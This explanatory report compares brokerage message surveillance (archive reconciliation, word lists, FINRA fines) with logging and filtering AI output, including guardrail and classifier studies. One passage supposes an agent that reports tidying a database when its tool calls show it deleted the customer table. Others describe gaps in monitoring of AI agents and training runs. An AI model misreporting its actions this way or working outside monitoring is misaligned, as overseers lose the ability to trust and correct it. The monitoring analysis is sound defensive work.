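| Other 197 accounts | 19,900 / 19,900 | 20,150 / 20,150 | 20,300 / 20,300 | 20,050 / 20,050 | 18,700 / 18,700 |
| All accounts | 20,117 / 20,073 | 20,345 / 20,306 | 20,520 / 20,469 | 20,277 / 20,170 | 18,906 / 18,801 |

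Over the week the server handled 100,165 messages and the archive received 99,819 of them, or 99.7%. A manager who saw only that percentage would probably miss two problems. The archive has nothing from the new broker, whose account nobody connected, and it has received nothing from the complaints mailbox since something broke on Wednesday night, perhaps because of a software update. Of the 346 missing messages, 123 are from the complaints mailbox.

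A daily comparison limits the missed messages to about a day's worth, provided somebody acts on the result. The person responsible should close the case only when the two counts match again. TD's experience suggests that a reply from the technology department saying it has dealt with the request is not enough.

Real counts rarely match this neatly. The server may record a message just before midnight and the archive just after. A mass email to 10,000 customers may be one message in the archive and 10,000 on the server, so the firm has to decide which it is counting. Duplicates are more dangerous because they can hide missing messages. If the archive had stored 346 messages twice, the weekly totals would have matched exactly. Matching each message's unique identifier solves this but takes more computing.

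A firm should also compare the archive with the queue in its review software. TD's unreviewed accounts were missing from that queue, so this comparison would have revealed the problem. A new account with 5,000 archived emails and none in the queue would have stood out within weeks.

Comparing counts doesn't reveal an account that is missing from both sides. To find one, the firm needs a list of people and systems from another source, such as payroll, software invoices or login records. TD's comparison with new hires was the right kind of check, but TD did it too rarely. Personal phones are harder to check because the firm has no count of the messages sent from them. It can look for indirect signs, such as an archived email that mentions a conversation the archive doesn't contain, or a busy broker who suddenly writes very little.

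### An inventory of AI text

A company that reviews AI output needs the same two things: a list of every place where a model produces text, and a way to check that the text reaches the log. The list is easy to get wrong because the visible chatbot may produce only part of the text. Other programs can call the same model through a programming interface, and agents produce commands and notes that no customer sees.

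| Where the text arises | How it can escape the log | What to store with it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer chat | A new version of the app goes live without a connection to the log | The whole conversation, the company's hidden instructions to the model, and any documents the software retrieved |
| Programming interface | A developer's script calls the model directly | The program, its access key and its instructions |
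| Agents | The log keeps only the final report | Each tool call (a command to other software) and its result, messages to other agents, and the account used |
| Employees' internal use | A team builds its own setup | The employee, the task and the version the employee finally used |
| Training and test runs, at AI developers | Staff regard them as experiments, outside the scope of monitoring | The run, the task and the agent's actions |
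| Unapproved tools | Employees use personal accounts | Often nothing, so the company has to look for the use itself |

Each entry also needs a timestamp, the model version and any decision by a filter. The log should include blocked text so that people can sample it. Records of agents' work need to be the most complete, because an agent might report in its final message that it has tidied a database, when only the tool calls would show that it deleted the customer table.

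When OpenAI's staff use coding agents in standard setups, a monitor receives the full conversation, including the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. In early 2026, less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mainly in custom or local setups. This traffic isn't a random sample, and engineers who build their own setups may well be running the most unusual experiments.

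OpenAI widened its monitoring later that year. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed, and the company paused access. It added monitoring of an agent's whole course of action before restoring limited access, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026). Outside testers still found gaps in 2026, including training runs that OpenAI did not monitor. In October, OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

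A coverage percentage depends on what the company counts as traffic. If training runs are not on the inventory, leaving them out of the log does not lower the percentage.

Companies that buy access to a model can check their logs against the provider's billing records. Suppose the provider's records list 500,000 requests in a day and the company's log contains 488,000. Breaking both counts down by access key shows that the log has all 410,000 requests from the customer chatbot and all 78,000 from a tool that summarizes documents, but none of the 12,000 from a data team's script that nobody had connected to the log. As with email, the overall rate of 97.6% would not have shown that one system had no coverage.

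Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle to logging ordinary chat. A million answers a day at about 2,000 characters each take up roughly two gigabytes. Privacy is a more serious problem, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and a complete log is a tempting target for thieves. A company can restrict who reads the log and delete old entries, but if it deletes everything after 30 days, it can't check older conversations when it discovers a new kind of failure. Brokerages have less choice because the law sets a minimum retention period.

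Unapproved AI tools are the closest equivalent to brokers' personal phones. An employee who pastes a client's file into a personal chatbot account leaves no entry in the company's log, and a model that runs on a laptop generates no bill. TD and Velocity both had policies against off-channel messages, but their staff still did business on unrecorded channels. A company probably has to offer an approved tool about as convenient as the forbidden one, and check network and expense records for any unapproved use that remains.

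A company can control an agent's access more easily than an employee's phone. It can route all of the agent's traffic through one gateway that keeps a log, and block every other connection. It can also set the gateway to refuse requests whenever logging fails, so that the agent can't work unrecorded. That would be drastic for a customer chatbot, because a logging outage would take the whole service down, but it makes sense for an agent that can change accounts or delete files.

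## Flagging messages with word lists

After a firm captures its messages, it has to pick out the few that a person should read. The simplest method is to check each message against a lexicon, or word list. Software will find every listed term in every message it can open, but nothing else, so the results depend on how well the firm writes and updates its list.

### How a firm builds a lexicon

A firm starts with a risk assessment, which lists the ways its business could go wrong. A firm that sells annuities to retirees needs to look for false guarantees and complaints about fees, while one that trades penny stocks has more reason to look for staff who talk up a price. Old complaints and disciplinary cases are a good source of terms because they contain the words people really used. In its 2007 guidance, FINRA asks firms to fit the list to their size, type of business, customers and location,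 and to include industry jargon.

The firm then turns each risk into search rules. The word "guarantee" catches a lot of harmless email. The phrase "guaranteed return" catches much less, but it misses a broker who writes "the return is guaranteed". A proximity rule flags a message only if two terms appear within a set number of words of each other. A rule that looks for any form of "guarantee" within five words of "return" would catch both phrasings and ignore most other uses of either word.

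A word list that includes "guarantee" will flag every email whose disclaimer footer contains the words "does not guarantee." The safest way to prevent this is to remove the exact text of the footer before the search. Skipping every message that contains the footer would exempt nearly all the firm's outgoing email, and ignoring "does not guarantee" wherever it appears would let a broker write "The company does not guarantee it, but I do" without triggering an alert.

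Attachments can contain information that isn't in the email itself. In 2007 FINRA warned that lexicon software could not read encrypted or password-protected files, and that staff could hide information from it in an image. Software can now extract text from many images, but there will always be some files it can't open. Flagging those files is safer than treating them as clean.

A firm must also be able to review messages in every language it uses to do business with the public. If the reviewer doesn't know the language, someone other than the sender or recipient has to interpret the message. Translating the English list word by word is unlikely to be enough, since a broker writing in Spanish may use a different idiom for "you can't lose". InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* reports that FINRA found reviews of electronic messages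 are often too shallow and may miss content that is not in English.

FINRA expects firms to keep their word lists confidential, because a broker who knows the terms can avoid them. Secrecy probably protects the less obvious terms best, since any broker can guess that "guarantee" is on the list.

The firm has to revise the list as products, slang and risks change. If a vendor supplies the list, the firm should regularly ask how well it works. Recording who changed each term, when and why lets reviewers tell years later whether a missing term was left out deliberately.

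### Three sample rules

The rules below are invented but typical. The first two apply to messages from staff and the third to messages from customers.

| Rule | Catches | Misses | Flags by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any form of "guarantee", or "can't lose", or "risk-free", outside the standard footer | "This bond is guaranteed to double." | "I'd put my own mother's savings in this." | "I can't guarantee that the form will arrive by Friday." |
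| "Text", "call" or "message" within five words of "personal", "cell" or "private" | "Text me on my personal number about the deal." | "Let's pick this up on the other app." | "Please call us if your personal details change." |
| "Unauthorized", "never agreed" or "without my permission" within ten words of "sold", "bought" or "trade" | "You sold my shares without my permission." | "Why do I suddenly own an oil company?" | "The CFO sold shares before reporters learned of the unauthorized payments." |

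Some of the misses are easy to fix. The first rule lists "can't lose" but not "cannot lose", so the firm should add the second form, along with common misspellings. The misses in the table are harder to fix. A firm could add "my own mother", but the next broker might mention a sister, and the list would grow with every case without covering all the ways to say that an investment is safe.

The distance limit in a proximity rule affects which messages it flags, as do the words. With a limit of five words, the second rule misses "Text me tonight once you've left the office, on my personal number." A limit of 15 would catch it but would also flag many more harmless messages.

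Alerts on trading have numerical limits too, and a badly chosen limit can make an alert useless. In June 2026 FINRA fined AOS, a Chicago brokerage that does business as TradingBlock, $210,000 for several failures, including a flawed alert for spoofing, which is placing orders one doesn't intend to carry out in order to mislead other traders. The alert went off only if the trader canceled the false order within seconds of making a real trade. Orders for thinly traded options can sit unfilled for minutes, so a spoofer didn't need to cancel that fast, and the firm missed spoofing by a customer account.

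### The cost of rare violations

Suppose a firm's staff send one million messages in a month, and 100 of them are violations. The lexicon flags 20,000 messages, including 60 of the violations. A reviewer spends two minutes on each alert.

- Precision = 60 / 20,000 = 0.3%
- Recall = 60 / 100 = 60%
- Reading time = 20,000 × 2 minutes = 40,000 minutes, or about 667 hours

That is roughly a month's work for four people, who will read about 332 harmless messages and spend 11 hours for each violation they find. The list is still useful, because the same four people would expect to find only two violations in 20,000 messages chosen at random.

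The list wrongly flags 19,940 of the 999,900 harmless messages, or only about 2%. Even if the firm could halve that rate without missing any more violations, precision would still be only 0.6%.

The other 40 violations are among 980,000 unflagged messages, or one in every 24,500. At two minutes a message, a reviewer would need about 817 hours on average to find one of them. So a firm might concentrate on its alerts and never look for the violations it missed.

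FINRA does not require a firm to read every alert from its lexicon, but the firm has to write down its reasons for leaving some unread. If the firm in this example read a random half of its alerts, it would save 333 hours but expect to find only 30 violations, so the recall of the whole process would fall to 30%. It would miss fewer violations if it mainly skipped alerts from rules that rarely catch any.

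### Three lists that failed

In 2017 FINRA fined Raymond James Financial Services $2 million over its email review. The DI Wire's *FINRA Fines Raymond James $2 Million for “Flawed” Email Surveillance* reports that the Florida brokerage had about 6,100 registered representatives in some 3,114 branches. Financial Planning's *FINRA fines Raymond James $2M over email supervision lapses* reports that the failures ran from December 2007 to September 2017. FINRA found that they let millions of emails escape meaningful review.

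The combinations of words and phrases in the firm's lexicon were poorly designed to catch misconduct that the firm should have expected from its business and its own earlier disciplinary cases. The firm did not periodically test how well the lexicon worked. It focused mainly on reducing false positives, and it understaffed the team that read the alerts even as email volume grew.

The example of one million messages shows why cutting false positives can look like progress. Suppose one broad rule produces 10,000 of the 20,000 alerts, and only that rule catches 15 of the 60 violations found. If the firm deletes the rule, reading time falls by half and precision rises from 0.3% to 0.45%. Recall falls from 60% to 45%, but the firm won't know this unless it reads a sample of the unflagged messages.

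Cutting false positives can be useful because reviewers with a shorter queue can read each message more carefully. A rule that has produced 5,000 alerts and no violations is a good candidate for deletion. Before deleting any rule, though, the firm should check which violations only that rule has caught. A short-staffed team may be tempted to skip this check, because deleting the rule shortens the queue immediately and nobody sees any violations that are missed as a result.

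Raymond James also did not review the email of certain staff who serviced customers' accounts. It applied only part of its lexicon to about 1,300 representatives, roughly a fifth of its total, whose branches ran their own email servers. An overall count of alerts would not have revealed these gaps, so a firm needs to check which rules run on which accounts.

FINRA described the result as an unreasonable risk that misconduct could go undetected. Its announcement doesn't identify any particular violation that the firm missed, but Cadwalader's *Broker-Dealer Fined $2 Million For Improper Monitoring Of Employee Email Communications* (2018) reports that the firm failed to identify "a number of problematic emails". Raymond James agreed to search its old emails, starting with the greatest risks.

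Wilson-Davis, a Salt Lake City brokerage with about 36 representatives, had a much smaller list, with 24 search terms. The firm chose them after talking to its email provider. Its president, who was also its chief compliance officer, alternated weekly between reading 100 emails that the vendor had picked at random and reading the emails that contained any of the search terms. BrokeAndBroker's *Sonny Corleone At the Toll Booth* (2019) quotes the settlement at length.

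FINRA found that the firm had not based the terms on an assessment of its risks or fitted them to its business, which was mostly in low-priced securities. Most of the terms flagged very few emails. Two terms produced the vast majority of the alerts, and at least one of them flagged mainly harmless messages. The firm did not evaluate or change the list from January to August 2013, the period FINRA examined. According to FINRA's summary, the firm accepted a censure and a $32,500 fine in April 2019, which also covered its random sample and its lack of written procedures.

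Bill Singer, who writes the BrokeAndBroker blog, thought the case against the list was speculative because the settlement does not specify how many emails the firm should have caught or what a better list would have prevented. He also mocked the 2007 guidance as circular because it tells firms to use an "appropriate" lexicon without setting a standard for one. Both complaints seem fair. A small firm can't learn from the guidance whether 24 terms are too few or 240 enough. But even without a standard, Wilson-Davis could have counted the alerts for each term, which would have shown that two terms produced nearly all of them. Reading the alerts would have shown that many were useless.

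Such a count can't show whether a term that never produces an alert is useless or covers a rare and serious offense that nobody has committed yet. Someone has to check what the term is for before deleting it.

The most recent of the three cases has the best figures. In June 2026 Merrill Lynch accepted a censure and a $225,000 fine for failing to report thousands of written complaints to FINRA. The firm invited customers who had called a support center to fill in a survey with a space for comments, and some of the comments were complaints it had to report. To find them, it used a lexicon developed for consumer banking products, although it had a different one for finding complaints to the brokerage in ordinary messages.

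FINRA did not publish the terms. A banking list might well include "overdraft" and "debit card", which would help little in flagging a complaint from a customer who can't access the money in a brokerage account. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Censures Firm for Unreported Call-Center Complaints* reports that most of the unreported complaints were about service, but some concerned blocked access to funds, missing account information, faults in the online system and security incidents.

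Nicholson reports in *Mismatched Compliance Lexicon Led to Thousands of Unreported Complaints at Merrill Lynch* that the practice lasted from January 2018 through December 2023. In 2023 alone, Merrill Lynch received more than 220,000 written responses. It reported 2,423 complaints from those responses on time but failed to report more than 1,600 others. The word list had flagged fewer than 15% of the unreported complaints.

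These figures put an upper limit on the list's recall. Take 1,600 as the number of unreported complaints, which makes 4,023 complaints in all. The list flagged at most 15% of the 1,600, or 240. Nobody has published how many of the 2,423 reported complaints it flagged, so assume in its favor that it flagged every one. Then

recall ≤ (2,423 + 240) / 4,023 = 2,663 / 4,023, or about 66%.

The list therefore missed at least a third of the known complaints. Its true recall was probably lower, because staff may have spotted some of the reported complaints without a flag. If more than 1,600 complaints went unreported, the list's maximum possible recall is also lower. Recall for the whole process was at most 2,423 in 4,023, or about 60%. This maximum is below the list's because staff also failed to report some complaints that the list had flagged.

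The list also affected how people judged the comments. The system attached a "potential complaint" label to responses that matched a term, and the firm's instructions for identifying complaints were clearer for labeled responses. FINRA found that staff often failed to recognize unlabeled complaints. A missing label means only that no term matched, but people can easily take it as a sign that a message is harmless.

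Merrill itself found the problem, told FINRA, searched the 2023 responses again and resolved the complaints it found. In January 2024 it removed the comment space from the survey, which ended the reporting failure but also took away one of the places where customers could complain.

### Why firms keep using word lists

Word lists take little computing power to run. *FLAME* (Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a phrase filter for chatbot output that checks a message in 4.3 milliseconds on average and uses a tenth of one processor core. At that speed it could check a million messages, one after another, in about 72 minutes. For a brokerage, buying a surveillance system costs more than the computing. Some commenters on the 2007 guidance warned that small firms might not be able to afford one, and FINRA allows those firms to review by hand.

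A lexicon is also easy to explain. A reviewer can see which words triggered an alert, and a regulator can read the rules and ask why an obvious rule is missing. At Merrill, the failure came from a list that anyone could compare with the one the firm should have used.

A word list also produces the same result for the same message until someone edits the list, so a firm can run a proposed rule over last year's email and see exactly what it would have flagged. The firm can update the list within hours, for example to add the name of a new fund it has started selling. However, the list will keep missing the same phrases until someone changes it.

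AI companies and their regulators still use word lists for some of the same reasons. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) is a Chinese national standard for generative AI services that took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to filter all their training data and lists keywords as one method, along with classification models and manual spot checks.

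### Where exact matching works on AI text

Exact matching works best on AI text when the forbidden item has a fixed form, such as an account number. A bank's chatbot may need to show customers their own account numbers, but it should never show them anyone else's. Software can find every string of the right length in an answer, ignoring spaces and hyphens, and compare it with the customer's own numbers. Payment card numbers are even easier to check because the last digit is calculated from the others. About nine in ten random strings of digits have the wrong last digit, so the filter can ignore most order numbers and phone numbers. It would still miss a number that the chatbot spelled out in words or split between two answers.

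The same method suits passwords, access keys and the names of confidential projects. It also suits a few banned claims with standard wording, such as "FDIC-insured" in a description of a stock fund, since US deposit insurance does not cover stock funds. Exact matching can also check that required text is present. If a person has approved a passage on fees for a chatbot to repeat, software can confirm that the chatbot included it word for word.

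Word counts can reveal a change in a model even when each use of the word is harmless. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and the company looked for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked the company to check for it too. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

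Months later, after another rise, OpenAI broke the count down by the personality users had chosen for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality wrote 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The breakdown led the company to a fault in training, which had rewarded the model for metaphors about creatures.

Nobody had to judge thousands of alerts in this case, because the totals were the evidence. A company could track "guaranteed" or "risk-free" the same way and investigate if the rate doubled after an update. But it would first have to think of the right word, and OpenAI found the pattern only after people had noticed the goblins.

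The company also had the usual problem with context. When it searched its training data for other overused creatures, it found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. It resorted to instructing its coding tool, Codex, not to mention goblins, pigeons and several other creatures unless a creature is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A language model can try to apply that exception, which a word list can't do because it matches words without judging their relevance.

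### Paraphrase, context and quotation

Paraphrase is a bigger problem with a chatbot than with a broker. A broker tends to reuse favorite phrases, which a firm can learn and add to its list. A chatbot may word the same false promise differently for every customer, telling one that "there is no scenario in which you lose money" and another that "your savings stay whole whatever happens". Plagiarism software has an easier task, since it has the original text to compare with, but *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) cites a study in which such software could not reliably identify text that a machine had paraphrased. Trained language models did considerably better.

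Word lists produce false positives because they ignore context. A filter that looks for "guaranteed" will flag "Your investment is guaranteed", which is usually false, but also "Your deposit is guaranteed up to the legal limit", which may be true. Filters also flag denials and quotations. If a customer asks whether a fund is risk-free and a chatbot correctly answers, "No, it is not risk-free", a filter for "risk-free" will flag the answer. A chatbot that quotes a fraudulent email to warn someone about it will be flagged too.

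Even so, the phrase filter that Bakulin and colleagues built for a medical chatbot did well in its own test. A language model wrote many example messages on banned topics, and software broke these into phrases of up to three words, then deleted any phrase that flagged even one of 20,000 safe messages. About 100,000 phrases remained. On 9,178 test messages, the filter had a precision of 98.7% and a recall of 90.9%, and it flagged 1.38% of the harmless messages.

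The high precision depends on the test set, in which 54% of the messages were on banned topics. If only 100 of a million messages were on banned topics, as in the brokerage example, the filter would catch about 91 of them and wrongly flag about 13,800 harmless messages, so precision would be about 0.7%.

Recall may also be lower on other tasks. The chatbot was supposed to stick to medicine, so the banned topics included cooking and programming as well as terrorism. A word list can detect such topics quite well because each has its own vocabulary, but a false promise about an investment uses much the same words as an honest description of one. The filter also has to be rebuilt for each model, since its results depend heavily on how closely that model resembles the one that generated the examples. A company that changes its chatbot's model and keeps the old list could repeat Merrill's mistake.

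Bakulin and colleagues removed every phrase that flagged a safe message, which resembles what Raymond James did. Unlike Raymond James, they then measured recall on messages whose correct labels they knew, so they could see how many violations the remaining phrases still caught.

They also found that false positives add up over a conversation. If a filter wrongly flags a share f of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in a conversation of t messages is

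1 − (1 − f)^t.

With f at 1% and five messages, this comes to 4.9%. In real use, the share of conversations with a user-reported false positive was only about 1.8 times the per-message rate, which the researchers attribute to most people staying on safe subjects. This difference is still a reason to measure errors by conversation when a filter blocks answers, because one wrong refusal can spoil the whole exchange.

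A school chatbot system in China uses a word list in a more limited way. Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, collected about 20,000 harmful keywords to check students' questions, but they allow only the highest-scoring ones to block a question outright. The score compares how often a keyword appears in unsafe and in safe examples:

score = [(unsafe with it + 1) / (unsafe without it + 1)] ÷ [(safe with it + 1) / (safe without it + 1)].

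Adding one to each count prevents division by zero. Suppose there are 1,000 examples of each kind. A keyword that appears in 90 unsafe examples and two safe ones scores about 33, so it is strong evidence of harm. If "drug" appears in 120 unsafe examples and 80 safe ones, it scores only about 1.6, even though it appears in more unsafe examples than the first keyword. Blocking every question that contains "drug" would also block many harmless questions about biology homework.

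A brokerage could score its own terms in the same way, but it would need labeled examples from outside its alerts. Messages that the list had already flagged would show which existing terms work badly, but not which terms are missing.

The remaining keywords don't block anything until a trained classifier has checked the context. Students ask harmless questions that contain "hate speech" or "commit crimes", and a school presumably wants the chatbot to answer them. The classifier also checks questions that contain no keyword, since a student can ask for something dangerous in ordinary words.

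## Flagging messages with trained classifiers and language models

Besides word lists, firms can use trained classifiers, which learn from labeled examples, and reviewer models, which are language models that judge text against a written policy. Both can take account of paraphrase and context, so they can flag a false promise even if nobody has listed its wording. But it is harder to predict what they will miss than what a word list will miss.

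### How a classifier scores a message

Developers train a classifier on messages that people have labeled as violations or harmless. In one of the simplest kinds, logistic regression, each word has a weight. Training raises the weights of words that are more common in violations and lowers the weights of words that are more common in harmless messages. For a new message, the software adds the weights of its words to a fixed starting value. It then converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

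score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the starting value is −4 and the weights are 2.5 for "guaranteed", 1.5 for "return", 1 for "savings", −2 for "form", −1 for "Friday" and zero for every other word. "Your savings will earn a guaranteed return" has a total of 1 and scores 0.73. "The form is guaranteed to arrive by Friday" has a total of −4.5 and scores 0.01. The firm sets a threshold, and the software flags every message that scores above it. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag only the first message, though both contain "guaranteed".

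This classifier still uses single words. More advanced ones use a neural network to turn the whole message into a list of numbers. Messages with similar meanings get similar lists, so "Your savings stay whole whatever happens" may score much like "you can't lose money", although they share almost no words.

Labeled violations are hard to collect. If one message in 10,000 is a violation, a firm would have to read about ten million random messages to find 1,000 violations. Old alerts from a word list are a quicker source, but a classifier trained on them may miss much of what the list missed.

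The labels also contain mistakes. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), a study of a central bank's notes on its interviews with firms, reports that an individual annotator found 91% of the passages that the majority of annotators had assigned to a topic. It also compared a word list with a language-model classifier and recommended the classifier to users who mainly want to avoid false positives. Interview notes are easier to classify than a broker's emails, since nobody writing them is trying to hide the topic.

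### How a reviewer model applies a policy

A reviewer model can start without labeled examples. The firm gives the model a policy, the message and perhaps the messages around it, and the model writes a verdict. The policy might be: "Flag any statement that a customer cannot lose money on an investment that can fall in value. Do not flag denials, quotations, or correct statements about insured deposits."

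Some systems also provide a score. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, so the firm can use the probability of the word "violation" as the score and set a threshold, as with a classifier.

When a rule changes, the firm can edit the reviewer model's policy the same day, whereas a classifier needs new examples and more training. The firm still needs labeled messages to measure how often the reviewer model is right.

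Many products combine the two methods. A guard model is a language model that developers have trained further on labeled examples of safe and unsafe text. Its output depends on both this training and the policy it is given, which may conflict.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold for flagging a message reduces missed violations but adds false positives. The figures below are invented and assume a classifier that reads one million messages containing 100 violations.

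| Threshold | Messages flagged | Violations caught | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 40 | 60 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 70 | 30 | 3.5% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 90 | 10 | 0.9% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 40,000 | 97 | 3 | 0.24% | 97% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches seven more violations and adds 30,000 alerts. At two minutes an alert, that is about 143 hours of reading for each extra violation. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.8 requires only two hours per extra violation. A firm might accept the longer reading time for insider trading but not for a missing disclaimer, so it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each kind of violation.

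A score of 0.99 does not usually mean a 99% chance of a violation. Developers often train classifiers on equal numbers of violations and harmless messages, because otherwise the software would see too few violations. If the scores are accurate for that mix, the firm has to adjust them for the real base rate, b:

real odds = score / (1 − score) × b / (1 − b).

If a message scores 0.99 and one in 10,000 messages is a violation, the odds that this message is a violation are 99 × 1/9,999, or about 0.01. That is roughly a 1% chance, so a reviewer who sees "99%" next to the alert could easily be misled.

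### What financial firms report

Brokerages were already using AI to review messages in 2020. Some told FINRA (2020) that it could pick up tone, slang and code words that a word list would miss. Firms also expected far fewer false positives, which would give staff more time for the remaining alerts. FINRA reported these claims but said it does not validate the effectiveness of any particular tool.

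Progress since then seems slow. The FCA's *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* (2025) surveyed eleven wholesale banks. It found firms adding language-processing software to their word lists, but still only exploring the use of AI to filter out false alerts. *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey in which more than 90% of institutions still had alert-heavy systems and false positives had not meaningfully improved since 2024. In the same survey, 52% of firms rated false positives a highly significant problem. Shield, which sells surveillance software, commissioned the survey and benefits if banks feel they need a better product. But the lack of improvement also reflects poorly on vendors, since the banks had been spending more on AI.

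The trade publication A-Team Insight describes a firm that cut its alerts by 98%, from about 900,000 to 16,000, by tuning a language model. The report doesn't give the number of violations among the removed alerts, so readers can't tell whether the model did better than deleting the same number at random. Several firms in the same report doubted the practical value of vendors' AI.

Claims of better results in daily use therefore come mostly from vendors and from firms describing their own systems, and are usually based on alert counts. Experiments on test data provide better evidence of how often systems miss messages they should flag.

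### General guardrails on financial questions

A guardrail is software that checks whether the text entering or leaving an AI system breaks a rule. Most widely used guardrails look for general harms such as violence, hate speech and sexual content. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested four of them on financial material at Bloomberg, the financial data company.

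The data came from four exercises in which staff tried to make question-answering systems produce unacceptable answers. At least three trained annotators labeled most of the examples, using categories that included investment advice, confidential information and market abuse. The set had 10,400 questions, 5,898 of them unsafe, and 7,340 answers, 772 of them unsafe. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no guardrail should flag.

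With their default instructions, the guardrails flagged at most 0.5% of the ordinary questions, but they caught no more than 22% of the unsafe questions and 12% of the unsafe answers. Almost all of them missed "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a fund that tracks the US stock market. The question is harmless between friends, but a company that isn't allowed to give investment advice needs its chatbot to handle it differently.

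The researchers then added the financial categories to the guardrails' instructions, which barely helped three of the four. The fourth, Google's ShieldGemma, caught 35% of the unsafe questions, up from 10%, but it also flagged 32.8% of the ordinary ones. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that training on one set of categories had made the guardrails hard to adapt to another. A company that buys a guard model and adds its own policy to the instructions may find that the model doesn't follow it.

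### FinGuard and non-compliant answers

A guard model trained on financial rules does much better. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with 3,120 documents from Chinese financial regulators. A language model extracted prohibited behaviors from the documents, and software grouped these into categories. Three senior experts then corrected the categories. The final list has 11 main categories, such as money laundering and consumer rights violations, and 35 subcategories.

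Next, a language model wrote questions that sought help with each kind of violation, along with disguised versions. It also wrote a similar but harmless question for each one. For example, "How to fabricate financial statements" was paired with "How to identify fabricated financial statements". Without the harmless questions, a classifier could learn to flag any mention of fabricated statements. A range of models then answered the questions, including some whose safety training had been removed.

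The researchers used part of this material to train FinGuard, a fairly small model with eight billion parameters. Three financial experts labeled 1,050 of the exchanges for the test, FinGuard-Bench. They agreed on 86.9% of labels at first, then discussed the rest and discarded 30 that they could not settle. Identifying some violations is therefore a matter of judgment, even for specialists.

The study reports results as F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are:

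F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The last row of the table gives a useful comparison, derived from the shares of unsafe questions (72.9%) and unsafe answers (30.9%) in the test.

| Model | F1 on questions | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, a large general model | 78.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.1, a large general model | 74.3% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, a guard model, strict setting | 35.5% | 73.5% |
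| Qwen3Guard, loose setting | 11.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, a guard model | 23.9% | 28.9% |
| Flagging everything | 84.4% | 47.2% |

Flagging every question would have scored higher than any of the general models did on questions. The scores on answers are more informative because most answers in the test were safe. On answers, the large general models scored about 17 points higher than flagging everything would have, and FinGuard scored another 21 points above them. The general models were given only the written categories, and newer ones may do better. FinGuard had a considerable advantage because it was trained on nearly half a million examples made in the same way as the test.

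Qwen3Guard's two settings show how much a threshold can matter. The model has a middle category for controversial text, which the two settings treat differently. The choice of setting changed the average F1 on answers by less than one point on general safety tests, but by 54 points on FinGuard-Bench. A company that chose the loose setting after seeing the general results would have had no warning of the larger gap.

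The test also shows why software should read both the question and the answer. In 44.9% of the exchanges, the question was unsafe but the answer was safe, presumably often because the model refused. In 2.9%, a harmless question received an unsafe answer. Checking only the questions would produce many false positives and miss the unsafe answers to harmless questions.

FinGuard would still generate many alerts at a realistic base rate. If its precision and recall on answers were both 85%, it would have flagged about 6.7% of the safe answers in the test. At those rates, among a million answers with 100 violations, it would catch 85 violations and wrongly flag about 67,000 safe answers. The number of false alerts would probably be lower in practice, because the test contains many harmless answers to suspicious questions and ordinary traffic contains few.

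Dou and colleagues also adapted FinGuard to ten policy documents from other sources without any human-labeled training examples. They trained the model on questions that it wrote from the policies and classified itself. Its F1 on 100 new questions rose from 68.4% to 93.6%, which means it caught 88 unsafe questions, up from 52. But all 100 questions were unsafe, so false positives could not lower the score, and a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A company would need to add harmless questions to the test before relying on the model.

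### Which manipulation reviewer models recognize

Brokerages monitor trades as well as messages. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewer models on synthetic trading records. Each model was given a marked trade or order with up to four records on either side, and judged whether the marked record belonged to a pattern of manipulation. The test used 900 marked records, half of them manipulative. For comparison, the researchers trained a logistic regression on 900 other labeled records.

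The test covered spoofing and four other patterns:

- Wash trading is buying and selling with oneself to create false activity.
- A pump-and-dump scheme pushes up a price and then sells.
- Churning is excessive trading in an account.
- Marking the close is trading near the end of a period to affect the final price.

| F1 by pattern | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Logistic regression |
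|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash trading | 66.7% | 73.4% | 69.6% | 69.0% | 81.3% |
| Spoofing | 80.6% | 83.5% | 74.9% | 75.9% | 100.0% |
| Pump-and-dump | 36.6% | 45.5% | 71.4% | 43.5% | 76.8% |
| Churning | 66.4% | 80.0% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 88.0% |
| Marking the close | 52.5% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.5% | 100.0% |
| Overall | 60.6% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 62.4% | 89.2% |

Flagging every record would score 66.7%, and two of the four language models had overall scores below that. Averages also hide large differences between types of manipulation. Claude Fable was good at detecting spoofing, where the canceled orders are visible in the records, but poor at detecting pump-and-dump schemes, so a firm that tested it only on spoofing would badly overestimate it.

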